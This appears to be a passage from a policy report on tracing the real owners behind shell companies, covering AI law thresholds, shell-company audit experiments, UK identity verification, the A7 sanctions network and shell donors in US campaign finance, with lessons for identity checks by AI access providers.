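Access providers could never have searched FinCEN's database, which was open only to authorities and to banks carrying out checks. It would have helped with AI misuse later, when an investigator wanted to trace Larkmoor to Dunn. Dunn could have chosen to report only the acquaintance's name, but that would have been a false statement to the government, which carries its own penalties.

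Congress wrote 23 fairly careful exemptions, then let officials add more without limiting how much of the Act's coverage they could remove. A drafter who wants flexibility can make any added exemption lapse after two years unless the legislature approves it, or can bar officials from exempting all organisations formed in a particular place.

### Size thresholds in AI law

AI laws mostly set their thresholds by size, but in the opposite direction from the CTA, with the heaviest duties falling on the largest companies. The laws discussed here regulate developers and do not require them to identify customers. But a rule requiring deployers to be identified would need a similar threshold if it excused small access providers, so it is worth studying how these laws word theirs.

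California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the state laws use revenue only to identify "large" frontier developers, which face additional requirements. California and New York set the threshold at $500 million a year. California includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, whether control is direct or indirect.

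The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is more elaborate. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Anyone who trains a model above the same computing threshold is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. It is "very large" if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

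| Law | Status in December 2026 | Test for heavier duties | Ownership filing | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Revenue above $500 million a year | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Yes | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Revenue | Yes | $3 million for repeat violations |
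| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months | Yes | $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model; $1 million per violation per day for transparency and reporting failures; $10,000 a day for registration failures |

The 36-month window makes it hard for a developer to get below the threshold by having one quiet year. Officials would recalculate the totals on the first day of every month, and the spending test applies however a company books its costs. Still, a developer must meet both tests to count as large, so a laboratory that spends $5 billion of investors' money and sells almost nothing would have only the basic duties.

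The thresholds also omit predecessors, so if a developer sells its models and equipment to a new company that it does not control, the new company's 36-month totals start from zero. The bill's ownership disclosure, by contrast, does cover people who owned part of a predecessor. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if cheaper training allowed much smaller companies to build dangerous models.

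A more basic problem is that the definition of "affiliate" always requires an intermediary. It covers an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", is controlled by "such other entity" through "such intermediary", or is under common control with it through the intermediary. Read literally, the definition excludes a parent company that directly owns all of a subsidiary's shares. The bill's definitions section also does not define "control" or "intermediary".

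A court might well refuse to read it that way. Counting affiliates would achieve little if the rule left out the most common kind of corporate group. The bill also contains other signs of hurried editing, such as several references to lettered subsections of a definitions section whose entries are numbered, apparently left over from an earlier draft. But a company facing penalties of up to $1 million a day would have good reason to insist on the literal wording. American securities regulations avoid the problem by covering anyone who controls a company "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries".

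Large developers would also have to register. They could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which they would renew every year and after any material change. A privately held developer would name everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more, or has done so in the previous five years, while a listed developer would name only owners of 50 per cent or more. The Commerce Department would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

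The 5 per cent threshold is much stricter than the CTA's 25 per cent. It would cover all five nominees in the Tax Justice Network's example, but it would not by itself reveal the man behind them. The penalty for not registering is weak, though. It is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, and the rule applies to a company only after its group has spent $1 billion. The penalty of $1 million a day for transparency and reporting failures might also apply, because it covers the whole section that contains the register, but the text is unclear.

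The FRONTIER Act is not law, and neither house of Congress appears to have voted on it. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, so its faulty definition of an affiliate could displace California's sound one. That is another reason to correct the definition if the bill is reintroduced.

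### One group, two companies

Suppose a rule requires access providers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to identify their customers. An invented group, Alder, earns $600 million a year selling access to models. Its owners move half the customers to a second company, so each company earns $300 million. The same people run both companies from the same building, and any parent company has no revenue of its own.

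| Ownership after the split | Each company counted alone | Counting direct and indirect control | Counting only control through an intermediary, as in the FRONTIER bill read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns the other directly | $300 million: exempt | $600 million: covered | $300 million: exempt |
| One parent owns both directly | $300 million: exempt | $600 million: covered | Probably $300 million: exempt, since the parent is the controller and not an intermediary |
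| One company owns the other through a holding company | $300 million: exempt | $600 million: covered | $600 million: covered |

If the rule ignores affiliates, the split removes the whole group from coverage for some legal fees, and Dunn can buy from either company without an identity check. Counting both direct and indirect control prevents all three structures from avoiding coverage. Read literally, the FRONTIER wording oddly misses the simplest arrangements but covers a slightly more complicated one.

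Adding up affiliates' revenue can count the same money twice. If one affiliate sells $100 million of services to another, a simple sum includes that money first as an internal sale and again when the second affiliate charges its customers. A group with $450 million of outside sales could then appear to have $550 million. The rule should therefore exclude sales within the group.

A real developer of frontier models would struggle to divide its staff, computing power and investors between separate companies. Resellers can split up easily, as they may have little more than a website and a contract with a larger provider. Counting affiliates also works only if the authorities know who controls each company. If Alder's owners put the second company in a friend's name, the law may still treat the two as one, but the regulator sees two unrelated businesses with $300 million each. Sanctions law also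 depends on knowing who is behind a company, because it treats companies as blocked once listed persons own enough of them.

### Keeping exemptions that people can't borrow

There are often good reasons for exemptions. The strongest is that small firms pay for the same forms and legal advice as large ones out of much smaller revenues. Most of the small businesses covered by the CTA had done nothing wrong. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* cites FinCEN estimates that complying would have taken small businesses more than 150 million hours and cost them nearly $30 billion in the law's first two years.

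For a deployer-identification rule, however, exempting small customers would defeat the purpose, because the exemption would cover Larkmoor, which is as small as a company can be. It makes more sense to exempt low-risk uses. A provider could let anyone draft letters with a model after minimal checks, but ask for the owner's name before it supplies cloned voices for thousands of telephone calls. This approach, called activity-based coverage, has drawbacks too. The provider has to watch for customers who sign up for one use and switch to another, and a fraudster can do some harm with the low-risk service alone, for example by drafting false invoices like Dunn's.

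Small providers have a better claim to relief, but if they were completely exempt, people like Dunn would go to them. A lighter duty, such as a short standard form or the use of a larger supplier's checking service, would reduce their costs while still requiring every provider to check its customers.

Free speech protections make fundraisers harder to regulate. American courts treat requests for political and charitable donations as protected speech, and the Supreme Court has struck down several state limits on what fundraisers may charge. States can still punish fundraisers for fraud without having to license them. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Court allowed a fraud case against fundraisers who kept 85 per cent of donations and were accused of misleading donors about it.

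An identity check is a smaller burden than a limit on fundraising, since the customer can still say what it likes. But some political groups have good reason to fear a list of names that a hostile government could obtain. A rule could partly address this concern by leaving the records with the provider and requiring a court order for access. It should not exempt every organisation that calls itself political, because Zeitlin's committees would have qualified for that exemption.

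The third argument is that some organisations already answer to another regulator. A bank's supervisor knows who owns it, so a second report adds little. But overlap justifies an exemption only from duties that the other regulator imposes, and only while it imposes them. The Treasury relied on banks' customer checks when it exempted domestic companies from the CTA. Bisanz and colleagues report that FinCEN must by law change those checks now that it has narrowed the reporting rule, and it has not yet decided how. A drafter can therefore write the exemption so that it ends automatically if the other rule is repealed or weakened.

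An expiry date forces the legislature to look at an exemption again once people have had time to exploit it. Congress has considered this technique in AI law. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on model development for only three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The date should be the same for every company. If each new company instead received its own exemption for, say, its first two years, owners of phoenix companies could avoid the rule indefinitely by closing each one shortly before its exemption ran out and starting another.

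## Checking who stands behind a company

Once a rule covers a customer such as Larkmoor, the access provider has to find out whom it is dealing with. "Verification" can mean checking that an identity document is genuine, that the company exists, that a named person controls it, or that its stated purpose is true. A customer who has passed one of these four checks may not have passed the others, which is easy to overlook. The costs below are rough.

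| Check | What the provider does | Cost | Which shell passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document is genuine | Scans a passport or licence, perhaps with a live selfie | Minutes, mostly automated | Any shell with a willing nominee who has a real passport |
| Company exists | Looks it up in an official register | Minutes, often free | Every registered shell, including shelf and phoenix companies |
| Named person controls it | Examines ownership records; asks who gives instructions and who receives the money | Hours for a simple company, weeks for a chain of foreign ones | A shell whose nominee has consistent papers and a rehearsed story |
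| Stated purpose is true | Compares the description with the company's staff, website and trading history, and later with its usage | Hours at the start, then continuous monitoring | A front company with a real business, or a shell that behaves well at first |

Larkmoor passes the two easy checks immediately. If a rule requires providers only to "verify" their customers, they will probably do those two checks and little else, since they can then truthfully say they have complied.

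### Researchers who posed as customers

Corporate service providers register companies and sell them to other people, often with a nominee director included. International standards require that authorities be able to trace a company to its owner. In practice, this depends on the providers, because police powers stop at national borders and, around 2010, almost no public register recorded beneficial owners.

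In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that sell companies check their customers' identities. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails under those names to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Of these, 1,785 were in the United States, 444 in other members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in developing countries. In each email, the consultant sought a company to limit liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the provider needed.

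The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random, as in a drug trial. The placebo came from a resident of a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. A "corruption" version came from a consultant on government procurement in a country such as Uzbekistan. A "terrorism" version came from a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In other versions, the sender quoted the international identification rule, mentioned penalties for breaking it, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

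A reply counted as compliant only if the provider asked for a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID. Of the replies, 48 per cent did not meet that standard, and 22 per cent did not ask for any identification. One provider had answered an earlier approach by saying that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

Providers in tax havens were the least likely to make an offer without an identity check. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, calculate that a customer would have to approach, on average, more than 25 providers in tax havens to get such an offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and around 10 in OECD countries. In the separate American sample, 41.5 per cent of the providers who replied asked for no documents, and providers in Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming were among the worst. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017),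 in *Anonymous shell companies*, report the same ranking of country types and find that firms in tax havens responded when an email cited international law.

Regulation probably accounts for much of the difference. In several countries that regulate company sellers, the sellers almost always asked for documents, while the United States did not license them at all. But a country's formal laws were a poor guide to how its sellers behaved. Sharman (2014), in a blog post also called *Global Shell Games*, reports almost no correspondence between sellers' behaviour and their country's official FATF rating. The 2022 comparison used a broader index of financial-crime laws and describes the link it found as relatively strong, but the index accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation between countries.

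The next table gives the results by apparent risk for the international sample, which included only 63 American firms. The last column is the number of emails sent for each anonymous offer received.

| Version of the email | No reply | Refusal | Certified ID required | Lesser ID required | No ID required | Emails per anonymous offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% | 12 |
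| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% | 11 |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% | 18 |
| Quotes the rule | 48.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 9.0% | 11 |
| Mentions penalties | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% | 13 |
| Offers extra payment | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% | 17 |

A customer who looked like a corrupt official could get an anonymous company as easily as one who looked like a Danish consultant. Signs of terrorist financing made providers more careful, mainly in that they replied less often. The researchers emphasise that offering extra money reduced requests for certified documents from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent. But providers also became less likely to offer a company without any check, so the money did not make an anonymous company easier to buy.

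Quoting the international rule had little effect, but American providers reacted more strongly when the email falsely claimed that the Internal Revenue Service enforced it. Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* reports that anonymous offers in the American sample then fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. This suggests that a drafter should name the agency that will enforce an identification rule and make sure the agency does enforce it.

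The main difficulty in interpreting these results is that about half of the approaches in the international sample and 77 per cent of those in the American one received no answer. Some of those providers may have been avoiding a customer they found suspicious. The researchers later sent the firms that had not replied a harmless question about whether they were still in business. Most ignored that as well, so caution probably explains only a small part of the silence.

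### Banks and the second round

Banks have far more to lose than company sellers. Some have paid billions of dollars in fines for helping customers launder money or evade sanctions. For their next experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real companies and asked for bank accounts in the companies' names. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021) describes their emails to about 5,000 banks, each approached three times, and to roughly 7,000 intermediary firms. The information in the emails was true, but the researchers did not tell the banks that they were part of a study.

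The researchers varied the apparent risk by forming companies in different places, from New Zealand to the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan. Some emails also said the owner would not disclose his identity. The companies' stated turnover ranged from $500,000 to $30 million. Most of the 116 scholars surveyed beforehand expected banks to react strongly to these differences.

Banks answered 22.7 per cent of 15,563 emails and mostly treated the companies alike. Even a sixtyfold difference in turnover had no significant effect. Banks refused more often when a company demanded secrecy or had a link to Pakistan, but those still willing to deal with such customers did not examine them more closely. *Banking bad?* (2024), the published article by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, concludes that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all.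 It suggests that banks follow routines, which would explain why neither risk nor profit changed their answers much.

Banks also often identified the wrong person. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents would have accepted those of the company's representative, who did not own it. A clerk can easily confirm that a passport has arrived, but no single check covers all the ways a person can control a company.

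The team repeated the original experiment in 2020 and 2021, approaching company sellers more than 5,400 times. Offers of anonymous companies rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of approaches, while requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. Refusals also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent. Findley and colleagues call the comparison tentative because the two rounds used different lists of providers. The change is also small, so the safest reading is that there was no improvement. Several governments had opened public registers of beneficial owners in the meantime, but these accepted whatever people declared, including a British entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

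### How far the results carry over to AI

None of the firms in these experiments sold access to AI models. The researchers wrote to people, whereas a customer usually opens a model account through a web page, which handles every applicant the same way unless programmed otherwise. The researchers also recorded offers rather than completed sales, so some sellers might have asked for papers later. A company seller may never hear from its customer again, while an AI provider processes every request the customer makes. The experiments are therefore relevant to how well providers check people who open accounts, but have little bearing on whether providers could spot misuse afterwards.

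They do give a reason to distrust rules that take the common "risk-based approach". Regulators tell banks to check customers more closely when they seem more dangerous, but leave banks to judge the danger. If heavily supervised banks rarely adjust their checks this way, AI providers with no legal duty to identify anyone are unlikely to do better. A drafter can instead specify in the rule what triggers a check. "Establish the owner before the customer can place more than 500 automated calls a day" is easier to program and audit than "apply enhanced checks to high-risk customers". The 500 is only an illustration, and a fraudster would try to stay below whatever number the legislature chose.

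### Britain starts checking its directors

Companies House, which keeps the United Kingdom's company register, started verifying people's identities on 18 November 2025 under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A new director must now prove their identity before taking office. "People with significant control", the UK's term for beneficial owners, have 14 days to do so after the company is formed or reports them. Larkmoor opened its account a week after registration, so even an honestly declared owner might not have been verified by then.

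A director can complete the identity check online for free. Company Record's *Director ID Verification at Two Weeks* (2026) reports that it usually takes less than a day if the phone app works, or five to ten working days if the applicant has to use the post. According to ICAS's *Companies House approach to enforcement of identity verification compliance*, each person then receives a code that links them to all their roles on the register.

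According to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), about 90 per cent of live companies had complied after a year, and Companies House had verified people in more than 12 million appointments. The process led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for owners. This helps anyone who later has to find a director, but the figures do not measure how many criminals the checks stopped, which is harder to count.

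The remaining companies may matter more than their number suggests. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 11.4 per cent of companies were still on a route towards compliance or enforcement on 11 November. In August, ICAEW's *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance* had reported that owners were a particular problem. Some owners who do not verify may just have missed a letter, but hidden owners have good reason not to come forward.

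The Insolvency Service, which investigates misconduct by directors, obtained its first convictions for these offences on 16 September 2026. Its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes the cases of three directors of two companies. Two had kept acting as directors without verifying their identities, and the third had verified his own but let an unverified colleague continue as a director. The court fined them £80, £166 and £307, plus costs and surcharges. All three had received several chances to comply, and the two who had not verified did so before they appeared in court.

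Nothing in these cases suggests anyone was hiding an owner. Directors who sign accounts in their own names and live at known addresses are the easiest to prosecute. Fines of this size would be a minor expense for an operation like Dunn's. Companies House can also impose financial penalties, and some referrals have led to disqualification. *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement*, by the British campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, argues that the reform depends on such penalties because years of unverified entries had helped fraudsters hide.

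The British rules also began with gaps for some types of entity. According to *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force*, limited partnerships, companies that act as directors of other companies, and the officers of companies that own other companies were to be covered later. Until each gap closes, someone who wants to avoid the check can use a company in place of a human director or owner.

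If Dunn had registered Larkmoor in Britain, the acquaintance could have verified their identity for free and declared themselves the owner. Companies House would then have held a real person's identity with a false statement about control. This is still better than an entry for "Mr XXXXXX", another name on the old register, because investigators would have someone to question.

### A7 and the customer behind the customer

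A7 is a Russian payment network that helps companies trade despite Western sanctions. Promsvyazbank, a bank controlled by Russia's defence ministry, created it with Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan businessman. The network moved more than $6.9 billion through the international banking system to buy military equipment and goods with both civilian and military uses, according to a Financial Times report relayed by BlackSeaNews (2026).

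The US Treasury alleges that A7 worked through hundreds of "sub-agents". MLex's *A7 Network uses ‘constellation’ of sub-agents to access financial system, US says* explains that, as a result, no Russian or otherwise sanctioned customer appeared in the payment chain. A bank could look up the sub-agent, confirm that it existed and verify its director without learning who the sub-agent was paying for. *Теневые миллиарды Кремля* (2026), from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, adds that forged documents helped move the money through accounts at well-known banks.

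Tracing the money backwards could also fail, because an investigator who identified every company in a payment chain might still find only cash at the start. Rowley (2026), in *Kremlin payment firm A7 has been pumping billions in ‘untraceable’ cash*, describes documents according to which A7 handled at least 283 tons of rouble banknotes collected in Moscow's trading halls.

Britain placed restrictions on A7 in May 2026. It later issued its first nationwide warning against sanctions evasion, which concerned A7's network, according to The Insider's *UK to double fines for evading sanctions against Russia* (2026). The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026) reports that in October the United States designated A7 a transnational criminal organisation, and FinCEN proposed banning certain transfers involving its sub-agents. Including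 the sub-agents matters because a ban on A7's name alone would miss companies that do not use it. But A7 may be able to replace a sub-agent quickly. OCCRP's *There Will Be No Trace* (2026) found brokers on the messaging service Telegram openly advertising payment routes through layers of intermediaries.

A sub-agent in this scheme resembles an AI reseller, so an access provider needs to ask whether a customer is buying for itself and compare the answer with how the account is used. A small consultancy that sends requests around the clock in nine languages is probably reselling access.

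### Why one check at the start is not enough

Liang (2026), in *Business identity checks face limits*, cites the A7 case and the British prosecutions as signs that static checks fail when ownership and risk change. The three late directors are weak evidence for that, but the general point is sound. A company that is sold keeps its name, number and registration date, and usually its supplier accounts. If Dunn buys a shelf company that already has an account with an AI provider, the provider's records still describe the seller.

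British law requires a company's new owners to verify their identity, but the 14-day deadline starts only once the company has reported the change of ownership. If the buyer keeps the old director in place and reports nothing, the register stays the same, and the director becomes a nominee without having to pass a new check.

Nominees pass repeated checks because most of what they present is true. A second selfie a year later only confirms again that the face matches a genuine passport. To expose a nominee, a provider has to examine who controls the company, including who gives instructions, who pays, who benefits, and whether the supposed owner can explain the business in an unscheduled conversation. It can also check how many companies the person acts for, since some professional nominees act for hundreds. A code that links each person to all their roles, like the British one, should make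 these nominees easier to notice.

A provider can repeat its checks every year or when something changes. Larkmoor would never face a yearly check, so it makes more sense to check again when a new director, owner or payment source appears, or when the customer switches from drafting letters to cloning voices. Contracts can require customers to report a sale of the company within a few days and let the provider suspend those that do not. Dunn would ignore that duty, but the breach would let the provider close the account without first proving fraud.

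### Forged and stolen documents

AI has made the cheapest of the four checks less reliable. In November 2024, FinCEN warned financial institutions about a rise in reports of suspected deepfake fraud, including forged documents meant to defeat identity checks (Popular AI and Geudens, 2026, *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*). Because only suspected fraud is reported, changes in the number of reports don't show how many forgeries go undetected.

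Genuine documents can also be stolen. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy customers' data, including images of their identity documents. Checking for forgery won't catch a stolen image of a real passport, but comparing the applicant's live face with the passport photo can, unless the thief can imitate the holder's face.

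An uploaded photograph of an identity document should therefore not be treated as strong evidence by itself. Many modern passports contain a chip with digitally signed data. A phone can read this data, and a thief cannot alter it without invalidating the signature. Checking the chip stops most edited images, but as document checks improve, fraudsters have more reason to pay people who hold valid passports.

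### Privacy and the theft of identity records

The Coinbase theft also supports the main objection to identification rules, which is that they create stores of data worth stealing. Popular AI and Geudens, who oppose compulsory customer checks, argue this forcefully. European and American rules generally require banks to keep identifying information for five years after the customer relationship ends. Customers can change a stolen password but not their date of birth or, realistically, their face. The Coinbase thieves obtained no passwords, and even customers with excellent security habits had their data stolen.

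Identity checks on AI accounts raise a further privacy concern because people ask models about illnesses, legal troubles and unpublished work. A provider that links those conversations to a passport holds more intimate information than most bank records contain.

A rule can reduce these risks while still requiring identification. European and American banking rules do not always require passport scans or selfies, and a rule for AI providers could forbid providers from keeping the images after the check. The provider would record the person's name, the type of document, the date and the result. It could also accept confirmation from a government or specialist service that has already checked the person, so customers would not have to give a passport to every provider they try. This concentrates data in the checking service, which needs better security than any one provider. Providers should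 store usage logs separately from identity records, and staff should be able to link the two only under a court order or after defined signs of serious misuse.

In a cryptographic system with selective disclosure, an issuer such as a passport office digitally signs a set of facts about a person. The person can then use their phone to prove one of those facts, such as that they are a verified adult, without revealing the rest. The phone can also generate a pseudonym that is always the same for one provider and different for every other. If a provider bans that pseudonym, the person cannot return to it under a new company, and the provider never learns their name.

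Accountability requires someone who can link the pseudonym to a person, because a proof that reveals nothing to anyone would protect both Dunn and a dissident. The issuer or an independent body could hold that link and release it on a court order. Even then, the system would identify the acquaintance whose phone made the proof, so a provider would still need to check who controls the company.

### People and firms without the right papers

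Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document. Others have one that a foreign company's software does not recognise. Britain's free online identity check suits residents with a smartphone and a valid passport, but some others must use an authorised agent, who may charge.

Companies in poorer countries face a related problem. Under international standards, banks should treat the country where a company was formed as a sign of risk. In the bank experiment, banks refused a company linked to Pakistan more often but did not examine it more closely. This hurts honest firms, which are turned away without a chance to prove themselves. Obtaining the paperwork can also take years. The researchers had been trying to form their Pakistani company for two years when they wrote up the study.

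These findings suggest that country-based checks are inaccurate as well as unfair. Company sellers in developing countries were at least as careful as those in rich ones, and American sellers were among the easiest to buy an anonymous company from. A rule that required extra checks for every Bangladeshi firm but none for Delaware firms would burden many honest customers and leave Dunn unchecked.

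Matching the strictness of checks to how a customer uses the service, as in activity-based coverage, would also exclude fewer people. A customer without a passport could open a small account for text, with a spending limit and no automated calling, and gain more access as they built a record of ordinary use. For riskier services, the provider could accept other evidence, such as a local bank's confirmation or a live interview. It should have to give reasons for a refusal and let a person review it. The limits have to apply to the combined use of customers the provider has reason to think are acting together, or Dunn could get around them by opening forty small accounts.

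## Naming the real source of money: shell donors in American campaigns

American campaign finance law has long required the name of the person who actually supplied the money, which no federal rule yet requires of AI providers. Donors have tried to avoid this requirement by using companies that last only a few months. That is long enough because the election date is known and disclosure after the election cannot change the votes.

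### The ban and the company donor

The Federal Election Campaign Act prohibits making a political contribution in another person's name. A straw donor, who knowingly lends their name, also breaks the law, as does a recipient who knowingly accepts the money. The source of the money determines who the contributor is. The Campaign Legal Center, a Washington group that campaigns for stricter enforcement of these laws, cites a case in its *Supplemental Complaint* (2026) on a Kentucky election. A man made unconditional gifts to relatives and employees and suggested that they contribute the money to a political committee. Although the money was legally theirs, a federal appeals court held in 2015 that he was the true contributor.

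Donors used to give through straw donors mainly to get around contribution limits. A person who had given the maximum could give more through employees, and a corporation could give through employees when it was barred from giving itself. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that corporations may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. Another federal ruling that year led to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PAC donors have no limit to evade, but super PACs must report their donors, so someone who wants to stay unknown can still give through a company, whose name will appear in the report instead.

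The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the Act, has rules on who counts as the donor when a limited liability company (LLC) gives, based on how the company is taxed.

| Type of donor | Whom the committee should report |
|---|---|
| LLC with one human owner, not taxed as a corporation | The owner |
| LLC taxed as a partnership | The LLC and each partner, for a share |
| LLC taxed as a corporation | The LLC |
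| Nonprofit corporation | The corporation |

An LLC's owners can choose corporate taxation by filing a form with the Internal Revenue Service, and that choice also keeps their names out of campaign reports. This kind of entity shopping costs very little. The straw-donor ban still applies to all four types, but enforcing it requires proof that the company was passing on another person's money.

### W Spann and the deadlocked votes

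In 2011, Ed Conard, who had worked at Mitt Romney's old investment firm, gave $1 million through W Spann LLC to a super PAC supporting Romney for president. Truthout's *Federal Election Commission May Limit LLC Gifts to Super PACs* reports that Conard set up the company solely to make the gift and that it dissolved shortly afterwards. When the press noticed, he came forward and said he had feared for his family's security.

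Other donors did much the same in the 2012 election. Steven Lund gave the same super PAC $2 million through two dormant LLCs, citing "accounting advantages". Two companies only weeks old gave $12 million to the FreedomWorks super PAC between 1 October and 1 November 2012, and reporters traced the money to a FreedomWorks board member. The musician Pras Michel gave $1.2 million through an LLC to a committee supporting President Obama.

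No party may hold more than three of the FEC's six seats, and the commission needs four votes to open an investigation. Its general counsel recommended pursuing all of these cases except Michel's. In February 2016 the commissioners split 3–3 on each and then closed the files.

The three Democrats thought the cases were easy. In their view, if a person supplies the money and the LLC merely passes it on, the report must name the person. The three Republicans accepted that an LLC could be a straw donor but argued that nobody had told donors how an old ban applied to a right that corporations had gained only in 2010. For future cases, they proposed asking whether someone had "intentionally funneled" money through a company to make a contribution that evades the reporting rules. *FEC Dismisses Several Pending LLC Enforcement Matters* (Toner and Woodson 2016) recounts that one of the Republicans,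 Lee Goodman, told *The Washington Post* that "everyone should be on notice".

The two tests differ in what an investigator must prove. Bank records can show where money came from, but purpose is harder to establish unless the donor admits it, as Conard did, or the company has plainly done nothing but donate.

The groups that had complained sued the FEC. In June 2018 a federal district judge upheld three of the dismissals, as the law firm Wiley describes in *Court Upholds FEC Treatment of LLC Contributions*. The judge found the law vague enough that the FEC could reasonably decline to punish anyone, and did not rule on the Republicans' test for future cases because nobody had yet applied it. An appeals court affirmed the ruling in 2020, but neither court held that giving through a company like W Spann was lawful.

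The FEC's lawyers had advised dropping Michel's case, but criminal investigators with access to bank records found a foreign source for the money. The Justice Department indicted him in 2019 for helping a Malaysian financier put foreign money into the 2012 election, and a jury convicted him in 2023.

### What the FEC did after giving notice

Larry Noble, then general counsel of the Campaign Legal Center, expected the next case of this kind to produce a unanimous vote for enforcement. The FEC did reach some settlements. In 2017 the American Conservative Union, a nonprofit that had passed $1.71 million to a super PAC, and others involved agreed to pay a $350,000 penalty. In 2022 Thomas Chavez and his company Tomfoolery LLC agreed to pay $25,000 over contributions of $75,000. The penalties were about a fifth and a third of the sums involved. A rich donor might accept that price for anonymity,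 especially since most donors would never be caught.

In September 2024, four commissioners, two from each party, took a milder view, writing that a group of gifts from LLCs were failures to attribute the money correctly under the tax-based rules, not straw donations. The Campaign Legal Center describes this as a refusal to enforce the straw-donor ban against LLCs that have one owner or are taxed as partnerships. The commissioners' reading has some logic, because the attribution rules already determine whose name belongs in the report in those cases. But it treats concealment more like a paperwork error. It also does not obviously help a nonprofit corporation, which has no owners a committee could attribute the gift to.

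Prosecutors have been harsher. In 2022, Joseph Fuentes-Fernandez, who ran a super PAC, admitted setting up two shell nonprofits to pass hidden donors' money to it. A judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

### Tamarack Aspen and the Kentucky primary

Kentucky 4th PAC registered as a super PAC on 16 March 2026. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), its street address was that of a Staples shop. By 14 May it had reported spending $6,698,000 on advertisements against Ed Gallrein, who was challenging Representative Thomas Massie for the Republican nomination in a Kentucky district.

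One advertisement used an AI-generated video of Gallrein, a retired Navy SEAL, running away from a battlefield. WKMS's *AI ‘deepfake’ ads attack Massie and Gallrein in northern Kentucky GOP primary* (2026) found no apparent notice in the advertisement that AI had produced the images. Kentucky law allows a candidate to seek an injunction over a missing notice, so Gallrein could have sued the committee, but he could not have known who was funding it.

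The committee's first report covering its donations was due on 7 May, 12 days before the vote. It filed on 3 June, two days after the Campaign Legal Center complained. The report listed a single donor, Tamarack Aspen, Inc., which had given $3,500,750 in five payments in April. A lawyer in Ohio had incorporated Tamarack Aspen in Delaware as a nonprofit on 13 March, three days before the committee registered. Its address was a shipping centre in Dallas. The Campaign Legal Center found no website, premises or activity. It alleges that unknown people used the company to hide their contributions and that the committee knew this.

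Kentucky 4th PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on 10 June, lists five further payments from Tamarack Aspen in May, the last on the day before the vote. These brought Tamarack Aspen's total to $6,700,750. Five individuals had given $27,500 between them. On the day it filed, the committee returned its last $29,377.50 to Tamarack Aspen, leaving a balance of zero, so it may be unable to pay if the FEC ever fines it.

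Massie lost by 10 points. In July, WKMS's *A record-shattering $37M was spent on Kentucky’s Massie-Gallrein race* (2026) reported that the true donor was still unknown. Neither Tamarack Aspen nor the committee appears to have answered the allegation publicly.

### The Colorado committee

The Campaign Legal Center's *Supplemental Complaint* (2026) describes a smaller case in Colorado. Someone incorporated U.S. Accountability Project, Inc. in Delaware on 24 March 2026, again as a nonprofit. In April it registered a Colorado branch at a Denver law firm's address. The firm's head became treasurer of a super PAC, Mile High Accountability Project, which registered at the same address on 29 April.

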